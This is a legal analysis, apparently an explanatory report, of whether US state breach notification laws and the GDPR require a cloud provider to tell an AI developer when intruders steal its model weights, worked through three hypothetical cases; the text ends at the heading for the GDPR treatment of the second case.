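# Breach Notification Laws and Stolen AI Model Weights: Must a Cloud Provider Tell the Developer?

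## The parts of a notification duty, and a worked case

A breach notification law requires an organisation to tell others about a security breach. It must usually tell the people whose data the intruders reached, and some laws also require it to tell regulators or other businesses. California enacted the first such law in the United States in 2002, and all fifty states now have one, according to The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Proposed Model Data Breach Notification Law* (2024). Nearly all of these laws cover information about people, such as Social Security numbers and bank details.

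Companies that train large AI models can also lose the models themselves. A trained model is a set of files that can cost more than a hundred million dollars to produce, and it commonly sits on computers that another company owns and runs. If intruders break into those computers, the company running them may be the only party that knows. Whether it must legally tell the model's developer depends on which law applies and what the intruders took, so this section defines some terms and works through an example.

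### Weights, training files and the companies that hold them

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. According to NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, they determine what the model outputs in response to an input, such as a user's prompt. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

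Whoever copies the weights can run the model. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights from theft, pointed out that running a model costs far less than producing its weights. Producing them takes data, research and enormous computing power, and training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Besides the weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is the plan of how the model's parts connect, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). Those prices are from 2024, but the imbalance does not depend on the exact figures.

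The developer also cannot recall a copy. NTIA notes that developers cannot recall weights they publish on purpose, because people who download them can pass them on, and that a little further training can remove the safeguards. The same is true of a stolen copy if the thief shares it. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two.

Training files are everything else that training uses or leaves behind: datasets, code, logs, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through) and optimizer state (the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each weight). Their value is more mixed. Developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so other companies may already have much of it. Code and experiment records can matter much more because they contain the know-how. According to RAND's *Securing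 AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), this know-how, unlike weights, cannot be isolated as one digital object because it is spread across source code, documents, messages and experimental systems. An intruder who reads the training files may learn how to build the next model, while one who copies the weights gets the current model.

The developer is the company that trains the model and owns the weights, and the cloud provider is the company whose computers store or run them. Developers use providers because they need more computing power than they have built. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had computing commitments of roughly $800 billion when it filed to sell shares in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) lists some of the deals it had announced by then: up to 5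 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, another 5 from Google and Broadcom, and access to chips in two SpaceX data centres.

A chip can only run a model whose weights it can load into memory, so the weights have to go where the chips are. Even developers who guard their weights closely make an exception to allow this. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI's October 2023 statement that it did not distribute the weights of unreleased models outside the company and its technology partner Microsoft.

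### What intruders reach when they reach the infrastructure

A developer that rents computing power typically gets virtual machines, storage and an account for managing them. The customer does not see the layers underneath. The host is the physical computer that runs the virtual machines, together with the software that divides it among them. The storage system holds the customer's disks. The provider's staff administer all of this through their own accounts. "Reaching the infrastructure" means that intruders control some part of the host or storage system, or one of those staff accounts. Control of the host often lets them read the memory of the virtual machines running on it. Control of the storage system lets them copy a disk without starting the machine it belongs to. A stolen administrator account may let them do either.

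Disk encryption protects the weights if someone steals the disk without the key, but it doesn't protect them while the model runs. Ordinary chips cannot compute with encrypted weights, so the weights are in memory in readable form whenever the model is running. Some newer processors also encrypt memory against the host, a technique called confidential computing. If a developer uses it and it works as designed, someone who controls only the host cannot read the weights.

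Without such protection, a developer's weights are at most as secure as the provider's own systems, because whoever controls a machine can usually read what runs on it. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* starts from this point and argues that Anthropic was probably in breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety commitments. That charge is more contentious because it also depends on how one reads the policy and how well particular companies could resist particular attackers. Attackers also have reason to know about the provider's access, since *Picking AI's brain*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, includes a vendor's access to critical systems among the routes to stolen weights.

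The developer might not notice the theft because its security tools run inside its own virtual machines and account. They record who logged in, which programs ran and which files those programs opened. Someone who reads memory from the host, or clones a disk through the provider's underlying systems, may leave no trace in those records. Any trace would be in the provider's logs, which the developer ordinarily can't access.

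RAND saw some protection in the size of the files, since a theft of terabytes should be easier to spot than a theft of kilobytes. But data copied from the host leaves through the provider's network, where the provider does the monitoring. A thief can also send the data slowly. Two terabytes take about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection, but spread over thirty days, the same copy needs only about 6 megabits a second, roughly the rate of one high-definition video stream.

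The developer can sometimes learn of a theft without notice from the cloud provider, but only once the thief's own actions reveal it. Intruders may move from the host into the developer's account and leave traces there, demand a ransom, or post the model online.

### The breach behind California's first law

The first state breach law grew out of a similar incident. On April 5, 2002, an intruder got into a server at the Stephen P. Teale Data Center, a California state facility. The server held files belonging to a separate office, the State Controller, which ran the payroll. The files contained the names, Social Security numbers and payroll deductions of about 265,000 state employees, as UC Davis' *UC not impacted by recent hacking of controller files* reported at the time.

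The intrusion went unnoticed for a month. The Controller, Kathleen Connell, told the Associated Press (2002) that her own office had found it on May 7, during a routine security check. If so, the breach was discovered by the owner of the data rather than the data centre holding it. By UC Davis's account, the state announced the breach on May 24, while Skinner (2003) writes in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act* that employees learned of it on May 21. In a second Associated Press (2002) report, the Controller's deputy blamed the delay on a high-tech crime task force's warning that public notice would hamper its investigation.

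Nobody established whether the intruder had copied anything. The data centre's director found no evidence of it, but conceded to a state Senate subcommittee that they might never know for certain. Skinner thought it more likely that the centre had no information either way.

State Senator Steve Peace then rewrote a pending bill to deal with the affair. It became the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002), in force from July 1, 2003. Its opening findings all concern privacy and identity theft. The Los Angeles County sheriff had received 1,932 identity theft cases in 2000, up 108 percent in a year, and victims had to act quickly to limit the damage. According to Skinner, victims at the time usually took fourteen months to discover the theft. A prompt letter would let them cancel cards and alert the credit bureaus before a thief opened accounts in their names. The Sedona Conference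 adds a second aim commonly ascribed to these laws, to make organisations answerable for poor security and so push them to improve it.

The first aim does not fit weights neatly, because a developer cannot cancel a stolen model as a person cancels a stolen card. The developer can still change its keys, move whatever the intruders have not yet taken, and watch for others using its model. These steps all work better when taken early.

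### Five questions to ask of any notification law

Any duty to notify comes apart into five questions:

1. What information does the law cover?
2. What must have happened to that information?
3. How sure must the holder be that it happened?
4. Who must give notice?
5. Who must receive it?

In the 2002 statute, covered information meant a person's name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence or state identity card number, or a financial account number with the code needed to use it, and only where the name or the number was unencrypted. States have since added different items, such as fingerprints, passport numbers and login details. The Sedona Conference calls these lists static because they cover only the categories the legislature named. Gold (2026), in *A new day has dawned*, an article for lawyers on attacks against AI systems, points out that a thief can extract a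 model's weights without accessing anyone's Social Security number or bank account. There is a reason to keep the lists short, though, since people would start to ignore notification letters if every incident led to one, and a business may have to search terabytes of files by hand to find out whether it owes one.

A notification duty also depends on the event that triggers it. Some statutes require notice when data is accessed, and others when it is acquired. By The Sedona Conference's count, the vast majority of states require acquisition, though New York has moved to access. The difference matters in cloud computing, where an intruder can look through files at length without taking a copy. Many laws also excuse notice where harm to the people concerned is unlikely. Some attacks on AI fit neither "access" nor "acquisition". Gold gives the example of an attacker who sends a model thousands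 of ordinary queries and reconstructs an approximation of it from the answers, using the service as any customer might.

Whether a holder must notify often depends on how sure it must be that data was taken, because proof of copying may not exist. Logs may not go back far enough or record enough detail, and skilled intruders cover their tracks. The 2002 statute therefore applied where an unauthorised person had acquired the data or was reasonably believed to have done so. The Sedona Conference criticises states that use this kind of wording for giving no examples of what makes a belief reasonable. It also says that laws triggered by acquisition create a perverse incentive to keep fewer logs, because a business with fewer logs can more easily claim that it cannot establish a theft. Partly for that reason, its own model law would be triggered by access, even without acquisition.

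California divided the duty to give notice between two kinds of business. A business that owns or licenses personal information must notify the people the information concerns. A business that merely maintains the information for someone else must notify the owner or licensee "immediately following discovery". This second duty, the custodian's, is the part of the statute that comes closest to the position of a cloud provider. Under the 2002 text, the police could delay either kind of notice if it would impede a criminal investigation. The Sedona Conference's model law would let the parties agree by contract that a service provider will notify the individuals, while the business that handed over the data remains responsible for making sure this happens.

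It is easy to overlook who must receive the notice. Depending on the law, it goes to one or more of individuals, data owners, attorneys general, police and credit agencies. A provider could therefore comply fully with a law by reporting a breach to a government office within hours, without telling the developer.

### The worked case

Suppose a developer has trained a model with one trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, they take up 2 terabytes. Checkpoints that include the optimizer state are larger because common training methods store several extra numbers for every weight. At a typical 14 bytes per weight, each of these checkpoints takes up 14 terabytes. The developer also keeps its training set and the logs of users' conversations with the model, which include everything the users typed. Some of those users live in California and some in the European Union.

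All of this sits with one cloud provider. Intruders gain control of the provider's hosts and can read the developer's files there in unencrypted form. The provider finds out. The developer's own tools have shown nothing unusual. The cases differ in what the intruders took and in what the provider can establish:

- Case A: the intruders copied the weights and nothing else. The provider's network records show the transfer.
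- Case B: the intruders copied the weights and the users' conversation logs, and the records show both.
- Case C: the intruders were present on the hosts and could have copied any of the files, but the provider cannot prove that they copied anything.

Case A most clearly tests whether a law protects weights in their own right. In Case B, the developer might learn that its weights were stolen only because its users' data was stolen too. Case C repeats the Teale breach with a model in place of the payroll data.

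## US state breach laws

California has the oldest state breach law, and some of the developer's users live there. Section 1798.82 of the state's Civil Code applies to businesses, and a nearly identical section covers public agencies. CounselStack, a legal research site, has the text in force since January 2026.

In the worked case, the developer has the owner's duty to notify individuals, and the cloud provider has the custodian's duty to notify the developer. Both duties rest on the same definition of personal information, so neither covers anything outside it.

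### What counts as personal information

The statute recognises two forms of personal information. One is a person's name (a first name or initial plus a last name) together with at least one of these:

- a Social Security number
- a driver's licence, passport, tax, military or other government identification number
- a financial account or card number, with any code needed to use it
- medical information
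- health insurance information
- biometric data used to authenticate someone, such as a fingerprint
- data from automated licence plate readers
- genetic data

The other form is a username or email address together with a password or security answer that gives access to an online account, with or without the person's name.

The list has no catch-all for other sensitive data, so anything outside the two forms does not count, however valuable it is. Model weights, source code and trade secrets are not on the list. The legislature sometimes adds to it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Data breaches* (2025) records that a 2019 act added biometric data and more kinds of government identification, and that a 2021 act added genetic data. All of these additions were information about people.

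The users' conversation logs may not qualify. *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*, Dempsey's comparison of the state laws for an association of privacy professionals, points out that even the broadest lists, strictly read, omit IP addresses, phone numbers, browsing history and even a person's entire search history under their real name. Dempsey attributes this to the laws' original purpose, which was to warn people about identity theft and financial fraud.

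A log of conversations with a model, like a search history, counts as personal information only if it contains a listed item along with the user's name. With enough users, some logs will, because people paste in tax forms and ask about test results. The statute defines medical information as information about a person's medical history, their mental or physical condition, or "medical treatment or diagnosis by a health care professional". A user who signs a message and describes an illness may therefore have supplied both the name and the medical information, although a lawyer could argue that "by a health care professional" limits the whole definition. The provider storing the files may not know whether any log contains such a message.

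Stolen training files could trigger the statute for reasons unrelated to the model. Code and logs sometimes contain employees' usernames and passwords, and the definition of personal information also covers logins for work accounts. If intruders copied a configuration file containing a California engineer's username and password, they would, on a literal reading, have acquired personal information, and the provider would have to notify the data's owner.

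### Acquisition and encryption

California defines a breach as the unauthorised acquisition of computerised data that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information that the business maintains. Copying a model's weights without authority is an unauthorised acquisition of data, but it compromises personal information only if the weights themselves contain some.

The statute also has an encryption exception. A business need not notify people about encrypted data unless the intruders also acquired the key and the data's owner reasonably believes the key could make the data readable. According to Dempsey, every state breach law has some version of this exception. California defines "encrypted" data as data that an unauthorised person cannot read or use because of a generally accepted security method. In the worked case, the intruders control the hosts and read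 the developer's files unencrypted, so it doesn't help the provider that the files are encrypted on the disk.

The exception can still leave the developer worse informed. Without confidential computing, weights have to be readable in memory while the model runs, but a careful developer could encrypt old conversation logs with keys that never reach the provider's machines. If intruders then copy both the weights and the logs, they can run the model but can't read the logs. The exception removes any duty to report the theft of the logs, and the statute never covered the weights. Encrypting the logs therefore protects users but removes the only notice to the developer that the statute would have required.

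### The 30-day limit

Until 2026, California required owners of personal information to notify people of a breach "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay". SB 446 replaced this with a limit of 30 calendar days from January 1, 2026. The bill became law on October 3, 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 446* (2025). The 30-day period starts when the owner discovers the breach or hears of it from someone else. Owners may take longer to accommodate law enforcement, or if they need the time to determine the scope of the breach and restore their systems. If more than 500 Californians must receive notice, the owner must send the Attorney General a sample copy within 15 days of notifying them.

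The old standard had produced long delays. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Data breaches* (2025) counted more than 240 large breaches reported to the Attorney General in the first half of 2025, many of them reported more than a year after intruders first accessed the data. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a survey by an advocacy group that supported the bill, found that of the California notifications from 2020 to 2025 with both dates needed to measure the delay, only about 10 percent would have met a 30-day limit.

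But the 30-day limit applies only to the owner. FindLaw's January 2025 copy of the statute has the same sentence on custodians as the current text, except that "person" has since become "individual". Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025) explains that the owner's 30 days start when the custodian notifies the owner. If the provider waits two months, the developer still gets its 30 days, and users may first hear of the breach in the third month. The provider would have failed to give notice "immediately", but the statute doesn't define that term in days.

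### The custodian's duty in subdivision (b)

The statute sets out the custodian's duty in one sentence. The duty applies to a business that "maintains" personal information for an "owner or licensee", but only if an unauthorised person acquired that information or is reasonably believed to have acquired it.

The section does not define "maintains". On any ordinary reading, a company that stores a developer's disks maintains the data on them, and IAPP's *US State Breach Notification Chart* describes the custodian as "a vendor or other third party". A provider might reply that it only rents out machines and the developer maintains whatever is on them. That argument is more plausible for a bare machine rented by the hour than for a storage service that the provider manages.

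It can also be unclear who the owner or licensee is. For logs of the developer's own chat service, it is the developer. But if a hospital uses the model through the developer, under a contract that lets the hospital keep ownership of its conversations, the provider would owe the developer notice only if the developer holds at least a licence to the data. Otherwise, the provider would owe notice to the hospital, which it may never have heard of.

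The custodian has less room to delay notice than the owner. Subdivision (a) permits delay to determine the scope of a breach, but only for the disclosure "required by this subdivision", meaning the owner's notice to residents. The custodian may delay only under subdivision (c), when a law enforcement agency determines that notice would impede a criminal investigation. A provider that knows intruders took personal information therefore cannot wait to finish its own investigation before telling the developer. If it does not yet have reason to believe they took any, it can take time to find out, which could take weeks, because it has not yet discovered anything that the statute requires it to report.

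The only encryption exception in subdivision (b) comes from the definitions. A name with a listed item counts as personal information only when the name or the item is unencrypted. The definition of login credentials has no such condition. A custodian that loses encrypted passwords might therefore have to tell the data's owner, even though the owner would not have to tell anyone else. The legislature probably didn't intend this.

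Mintz's *California*, a law firm's summary of the statute, lists any waiver as void and unenforceable, so a provider cannot remove the duty by contract. The penalties for ignoring it are modest. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse describes enforcement through the state's unfair competition law, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Under that law, private plaintiffs who have lost money or property can get injunctions and restitution, but not damages. Mintz also mentions civil remedies for "customers" injured by a violation, but a developer that buys cloud computing would have to persuade a court that it is a customer. Neither route looks likely to compensate a developer for a stolen model.

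### Case A and Gold's analysis

In Case A, the intruders copied only the weights. The provider maintains personal information, because the users' logs are stored on the same infrastructure, and it has discovered an intrusion, but nobody acquired that information. California's breach law therefore does not require the provider to tell the developer that someone has copied its model, even though the provider's own records prove it.

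In July 2026, Gold reached much the same conclusion about the company that suffers such an attack, writing that the extraction of weights "may not" compromise personal information as the statutes define it. Gold adds that the existing framework gives companies little clarity. They risk public alarm and lawsuits if they notify too readily, and enforcement if they hold back and the incident becomes public.

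The California text supports this conclusion more firmly than Gold states it. Because the list is closed, a court would have no general category of sensitive data that could include weights. Gold discusses what happens to the attacked company and its duty to the public, not what its host must tell it, but the conclusion also applies to the host's duty because subdivision (b) uses the same definition.

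Gold's analysis also covers attacks in which nobody acquires a record, such as corrupting a credit-scoring model so that it treats one group of applicants unfairly. In Case A, however, the intruders acquired two terabytes of computerised data. The only reason the statute does not cover the theft is that model weights are not on its list of covered data. If the legislature added them, Case A would meet the existing test of acquisition.

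The weights might still count as personal information if the model had memorised some and could repeat it, such as a name with a Social Security number. California's AB 1008 provides that AI systems can hold personal information, but it amended the state's general privacy act, not the list in section 1798.82.

Other states' lists do not appear to close the gap. Dempsey suggests that Hawaii's may be the narrowest, because it covers only names combined with Social Security numbers, driver's licence or state identity card numbers, or details that give access to financial accounts. Illinois adds medical and health insurance information, biometrics and online logins, and California's list is among the broadest. Connecticut and Florida also cover location data. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which counts the District of Columbia as a state, found that 22 states explicitly cover biometric data and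 24 cover medical information. All of these items either describe a person or give access to an account, and none is confidential business information.

### Case B and the contents of the notice

In Case B, the intruders also copied the conversation logs. If at least one log contains a Californian's name and a listed item in readable form, the provider must tell the developer immediately, and the developer must tell the affected users within 30 days.

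The statute sets out the users' notice in detail. Its title must be "Notice of Data Breach", and it must use set headings such as "What Happened?" and "What Information Was Involved?". It must contain:

- the name and contact details of the business sending it
- the types of personal information involved
- the date of the breach, or an estimate or range, if the business can determine it
- whether a law enforcement investigation delayed the notice, if the business can determine it
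- a general description of the incident, if the business can determine it

If the breach exposed Social Security or driver's licence numbers, the notice must also give contact details for the credit reporting agencies. If the business was the source of the breach and certain identification numbers were exposed, any identity theft services it offers must be free for at least a year.

None of these items requires the developer to mention the weights. Even in the general description of the incident, the developer could write only that intruders reached its hosting company's computers and copied conversation logs, because the statute's definition of a breach concerns personal information.

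The provider's notice to the developer matters more here, and the statute is vaguer about it. Read literally, the content rules bind any business "required to issue a security breach notification" under the section, which could include a custodian. But the rules were plainly written for notices to consumers, since they require 10-point type and telephone numbers for credit agencies. On another reading, a custodian need only notify the owner "of the breach of the security of the data", in any form. An email reporting that intruders had copied the developer's user logs on a certain date would then be enough. Under either reading, the provider would not have to mention the weights.

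Alabama requires more of custodians. According to Perkins Coie's *Security Breach Notification Law Chart* (2025), a third-party agent must give the business it works for all the information that the business needs to comply with the notice requirements. A developer could use this rule to demand dates and a list of the user files that the intruders took, but not an account of what happened to the weights, because it does not need that information to notify its users.

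Even a bare notice would help the developer a good deal. The developer would learn that intruders had controlled the provider's hosts and, since those hosts also held the weights, could guess that the weights were at risk. It could then change its keys, move files and press the provider for its records. If the logs and the weights had been in different data centres, the developer might not infer from a notice about the logs that the weights were in danger.

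### Access, harm and deadlines in other states

A state's breach law generally protects that state's residents, so many of these laws apply at once to a developer with users across the country. The IAPP chart shows how much they differ. The entries below cover the notice that data owners give to individuals. Dempsey's comparison is the source for California's lack of a harm test.

| State | What must have happened | When low risk excuses notice | Deadline |
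|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Acquisition, or reasonable belief in it | Unless substantial harm is reasonably likely | 45 days |
| Alaska | Acquisition, or reasonable belief in it | No reasonable likelihood of harm, after an investigation and written notice to the attorney general | No number of days |
| Arizona | Both acquisition and access | Substantial economic loss not reasonably likely | 45 days |
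| California | Acquisition, or reasonable belief in it | Never | 30 days |
| Colorado | Awareness that a breach may have occurred | An investigation finds that misuse has not occurred and is not reasonably likely | 30 days |
| Connecticut | Access or acquisition | An investigation finds harm unlikely | 60 days |

The difference between access and acquisition could change the result in Case A. The intruders copied only the weights, but they could read everything on the hosts. If they read some users' records without copying them, that probably would not count as acquisition under California's law. In Connecticut access can be enough, so a provider that reasonably believed the intruders had viewed covered information about Connecticut residents might have to tell the developer. That duty would still concern only the users' records, so the developer would have to infer that its model had been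 stolen.

Alaska's law uses the word "acquisition" but defines it broadly. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's summary, the definition includes acquisition by a device that can "read, write, or store" information in numerical form. A provider in Alaska would find it harder to argue that intruders who displayed a record on their own computer had not acquired it.

Dempsey counts about 30 laws with a harm test. Arizona's test covers economic loss, Kentucky's covers identity theft or fraud, and Colorado's covers any misuse of the data. California, Georgia, Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota, North Dakota and Texas have no harm test. All the tests Dempsey describes cover only harm to the individuals in the records, so the loss of a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars does not count.

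In Case B, a harm test might work against the developer. Intruders who steal a frontier model may have no interest in credit card fraud. An investigation that found this could support a conclusion that the users face little risk, and a state with a narrow test might then not require notice.

Whether that finding would also excuse the custodian depends on how the statute divides duties between custodian and owner. In Alaska, it apparently would not. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse reports that an Alaskan custodian must notify the owner immediately after discovering a breach and has no duty to notify individuals. The harm test applies to the owner's decision about whether to notify individuals. This seems the more sensible arrangement, since the owner knows who its users are and what they are likely to have typed.

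A custodian cannot tell from the table's last column how quickly it must act. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that 20 of the 51 jurisdictions it surveyed set a deadline in days for telling individuals: 30 days in five, 45 in ten and 60 in five. The other 31 use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay". Surveys classify some states differently. Pillsbury's *California Data Breach Notification Requirements*, for example, lists Maine among the 30-day states, and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse does not. California and Alaska both require the custodian to notify the owner "immediately", without setting a number of days. In Alabama, the owner's 45 days can start when the custodian notifies it, so a slow custodian can delay notice to users, as in California.

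### Case C and the absence of proof

In Case C, the provider knows that intruders were on the hosts and could have copied any file, but cannot prove that they copied anything. Its duty to notify depends on whether it reasonably believes that they acquired personal information, and California's statute does not define reasonable belief.

The argument for notice is that an intruder who controls a host can access every file on it, and that intruders seldom break into a data centre without taking something. California also has no harm test that would excuse a provider from giving notice when harm is unlikely. Its statute applies when data is reasonably believed to have been acquired, as well as when it actually was, so a provider that waited for proof would be applying a stricter standard than the statute's.

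However, the belief has to be that the intruders took personal information, not just that they took something. If the provider's investigators find traces of a search for checkpoint files, that is strong evidence that the intruders wanted the model, but it slightly weakens the case for believing that they also took the chat logs. Clearer evidence that the weights were stolen can therefore make it easier for the provider to conclude that it owes the developer no notice.

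Some states favour notice when the risk of misuse is uncertain. In New Hampshire, according to Dempsey, a business must notify if it cannot determine whether misuse has occurred or is reasonably likely. Vermont requires notice unless the business "establishes" that misuse is not reasonably possible. In Colorado, a business that becomes aware that a breach may have occurred must give notice unless a prompt, good-faith investigation rules out likely misuse. A business with poor records would struggle to show that it was exempt under any of these rules. Alabama, by contrast, requires notice only after a determination that substantial harm is reasonably likely. These rules again concern notice to individuals, and a custodian's own duty may be worded differently.

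Dempsey suspects that some businesses facing these conflicts notify when in doubt, while others notify only when the law clearly requires it. Telling one corporate customer costs a cloud provider much less than writing to a million consumers, which is a reason to expect providers to be more candid. But a provider whose hosts serve thousands of customers would have to tell every customer whose personal information it reasonably believes the intruders took, and each of those customers might then have to notify its own users. A provider that expected all these notifications might well prefer to interpret "reasonable belief" narrowly.

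### Bills pending in 2026

Legislatures have continued to revise these laws, mostly to help consumers. Perkins Coie's *2025 Breach Notification Law Update* (2025) identifies a trend towards fixed deadlines, with New York and California joining the states that require notice within 30 days. It also notes substantial revisions to Oklahoma's law, effective January 2026.

Workplace Privacy Report's *Proposed State Laws for Breach Notification Could Reshape Incident Response Plans* (2026) describes two bills that were still pending in May 2026. New Jersey's Assembly Bill 1852 would require a third party that maintains records for another business to reimburse that business for notifying people and giving them access to credit reports. New York's Senate Bill 3078 would require a business that was the source of a breach to offer at least 12 months of free identity theft services. According to the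 article, the source can be hard to establish when a vendor hosts the data.

Under the New Jersey bill, a cloud provider in Case B would have to pay for the developer's letters to the developer's users in that state. The bill might improve security, but it would also mean that a provider that notifies the developer takes the first step towards incurring that cost. In Case A there would be no letters to pay for.

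## The GDPR's duty on processors to tell controllers

California's custodian duty depends on a short list of sensitive items, and the developer's users may never have typed any of them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead covers personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If the developer can link a conversation log to a user's account, the log is normally personal data, whatever the user typed.

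The developer in the worked case offers its service to people in the EU, so the GDPR applies to it even if it has no office there. EU regulators consider that the GDPR then also applies to a cloud provider that stores those people's data for the developer.

The GDPR divides duties between controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. For the logs of the developer's own chat service, the developer is the controller and the cloud provider is the processor.

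### The chain of notices

Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of or access to it. Intruders who read a log containing personal data have therefore caused a breach even if they don't copy it, though this is probably not the case in California. Articles 33 and 34 set out who must notify whom.

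| Notice | When it is due | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Processor to controller, Article 33(2) | After any personal data breach | Without undue delay after becoming aware of it |
| Controller to regulator, Article 33(1) | Unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it |
| Controller to individuals, Article 34 | If the breach is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk | Without undue delay |

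The processor's duty has no risk threshold. *Personal data breaches and notification*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists the exemptions from this duty as "None in the GDPR". This is because a provider that loses ten gigabytes of a customer's text cannot know whether it was test data or people's accounts of their illnesses, but the customer can. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national regulators sit, therefore leaves the assessment of risk to the controller in its breach guidelines (2023). The processor only has to establish that a breach has occurred and report it.

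Encryption doesn't remove the processor's duty either. The EDPB regards the theft of encrypted personal data as a personal data breach, even if the thief has no key. If intruders copy encrypted conversation logs, the provider must tell the developer. It would not have to do so under California's encryption exception. The developer can decide that the risk to users is too low to require telling the regulator, but it will know that intruders were on the provider's systems.

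Article 28 adds a contract to these duties. A controller may use a processor only under a binding agreement that describes the processing, including the type of personal data. Among other things, the agreement must require the processor to:

- process personal data only on the controller's documented instructions
- keep it secure
- help the controller meet its own security and breach notification duties, given the nature of the processing and the information the processor has
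- provide the information needed to show compliance, and allow audits

The duty in Article 33(2) binds the provider even if the contract doesn't mention it, although cloud contracts usually repeat it.

Article 28 also helps when the developer is a processor. If a hospital uses the model through the developer and remains the controller of its conversations, the cloud provider is a sub-processor. Article 33(2) mentions notice only to the controller, which is the hospital. But Article 28 requires the developer to bind the provider by contract to the same data protection obligations that the developer owes the hospital, so in practice the provider tells the developer and the developer tells the hospital.

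A processor that violates Article 33(2) risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This maximum fine is much larger than California's penalty of $2,500 per violation.

### What "becoming aware" means

The processor's time to notify the controller starts when it becomes aware of a personal data breach, which can be well after it notices an intruder. The EDPB considers a controller aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. Thomas Helbing's *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, gives a similar test of sufficient certainty that the incident affects personal data. The EDPB wrote its test for controllers, but Article 33 uses the same words for processors, and there is no obvious reason to read them differently.

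The EDPB allows a short investigation between the first alarm and awareness. It expects the investigation to start promptly and to establish whether a breach has occurred. Working out how much harm the breach might do can come later. Wyrick Robbins' *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines*, a law firm's article on the EDPB's worked examples, warns that a controller probably can't use its risk assessment to delay notification. A processor has even less reason to wait, since it does not have to assess the risk.

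The controller's 72 hours to notify the regulator generally start when the processor tells it about the breach. Suppose the provider confirms at 9 a.m. on Monday that intruders copied the conversation logs, and tells the developer at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. The developer then has until 9 a.m. on Saturday. As in California, late notice from the provider would not shorten the developer's time.

As with California's "immediately", nobody has defined "without undue delay" as a number of hours for processors. The EDPB's guidelines, which are not legally binding, recommend that processors notify promptly and supply further details in stages. A provider that waits for a complete account of the intrusion before sending its first notice is therefore going against the guidelines.

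### The provider that does not know what it stores

A provider can be a processor even if it only rents out computers and has no idea what its customers put on them. The GDPR's definition of processing includes storage, and a company can store data without reading it. The EDPB's separate guidelines on controllers and processors give a very similar example, in which a hosting company that stores an employer's encrypted files is a processor even though it does not determine whether they contain personal data. A company that rents out only floor space and electricity has a stronger argument that it is not a processor, because its customers own and run the machines. In the worked case, though, the provider runs the hosts and the storage system.

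However, the provider is a processor only for personal data. If a developer rents a separate training cluster and stores only weights and code on it, with no personal data in either, Article 33(2) does not apply to that cluster. The provider needs a way to tell whether the cluster the intruders reached holds personal data.

Article 28 requires the contract to state the type of personal data, but a standard form that thousands of customers accept online can do so only in general terms. The product may be a better guide to whether the customer stored personal data, since a managed database of customer accounts almost certainly holds some and a rack of AI chips may not. Checking the files directly is harder because the customer may have encrypted them, and a provider that searches them for names may be processing the data without instructions, which Article 28 forbids.

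The provider can also ask the developer whether the affected machines held personal data. To get a useful answer, it has to explain which machines it means and why it is asking, so the developer learns of the intrusion whatever the answer is.

This uncertainty gives a provider good reason to notify more widely than the text requires. Data about one identifiable person in one file is enough to make an incident reportable, even if the risk was low. Sending an unnecessary notice is somewhat embarrassing, but failing to send a required one may lead to a fine. The EDPB also expects a processor to report an incident to every affected controller. For a provider with thousands of customers on the same systems, the safest policy is to notify every customer whose files the intruders could have reached. A developer that stored only weights would then receive notice too.

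However, the provider does not have to adopt this policy, and the largest AI developers may benefit from it least. A developer that rents most of a data centre negotiates its own contract, and the provider's engineers may know which machines train models and which serve users. A provider that knows a cluster holds only weights has less reason to send a precautionary notice about it.

A provider could also argue that it never became reasonably certain that the intruders had reached personal data. This argument is weak if the provider did not try to find out. The EDPB links breach notification to the GDPR's security requirements, which it reads as including the ability to detect and respond to a breach. A provider that investigated promptly but could not get an answer would be in a stronger position.

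### Case A

If the weights in Case A contain no personal data, copying them is not a personal data breach, so Article 33(2) does not require the provider to tell the developer. That assumption can be challenged, because the EDPB accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that some trained models contain personal data.

The provider may also have to notify the developer because the intruders were able to read the conversation logs, and the GDPR covers access to personal data as well as copying. The provider would reply that being able to open a file is different from opening it. The regulation does not define access, so the answer may depend on what the intruders did while looking for the weights. If they opened any logs, they accessed personal data, and the provider must report it.

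It also matters where the intruders found the weights. A stored checkpoint is a separate file, but a machine serving users holds their current conversations in memory along with the weights. Intruders who copied all of that memory would probably take parts of those conversations too, which would turn Case A into Case B.

### Case B

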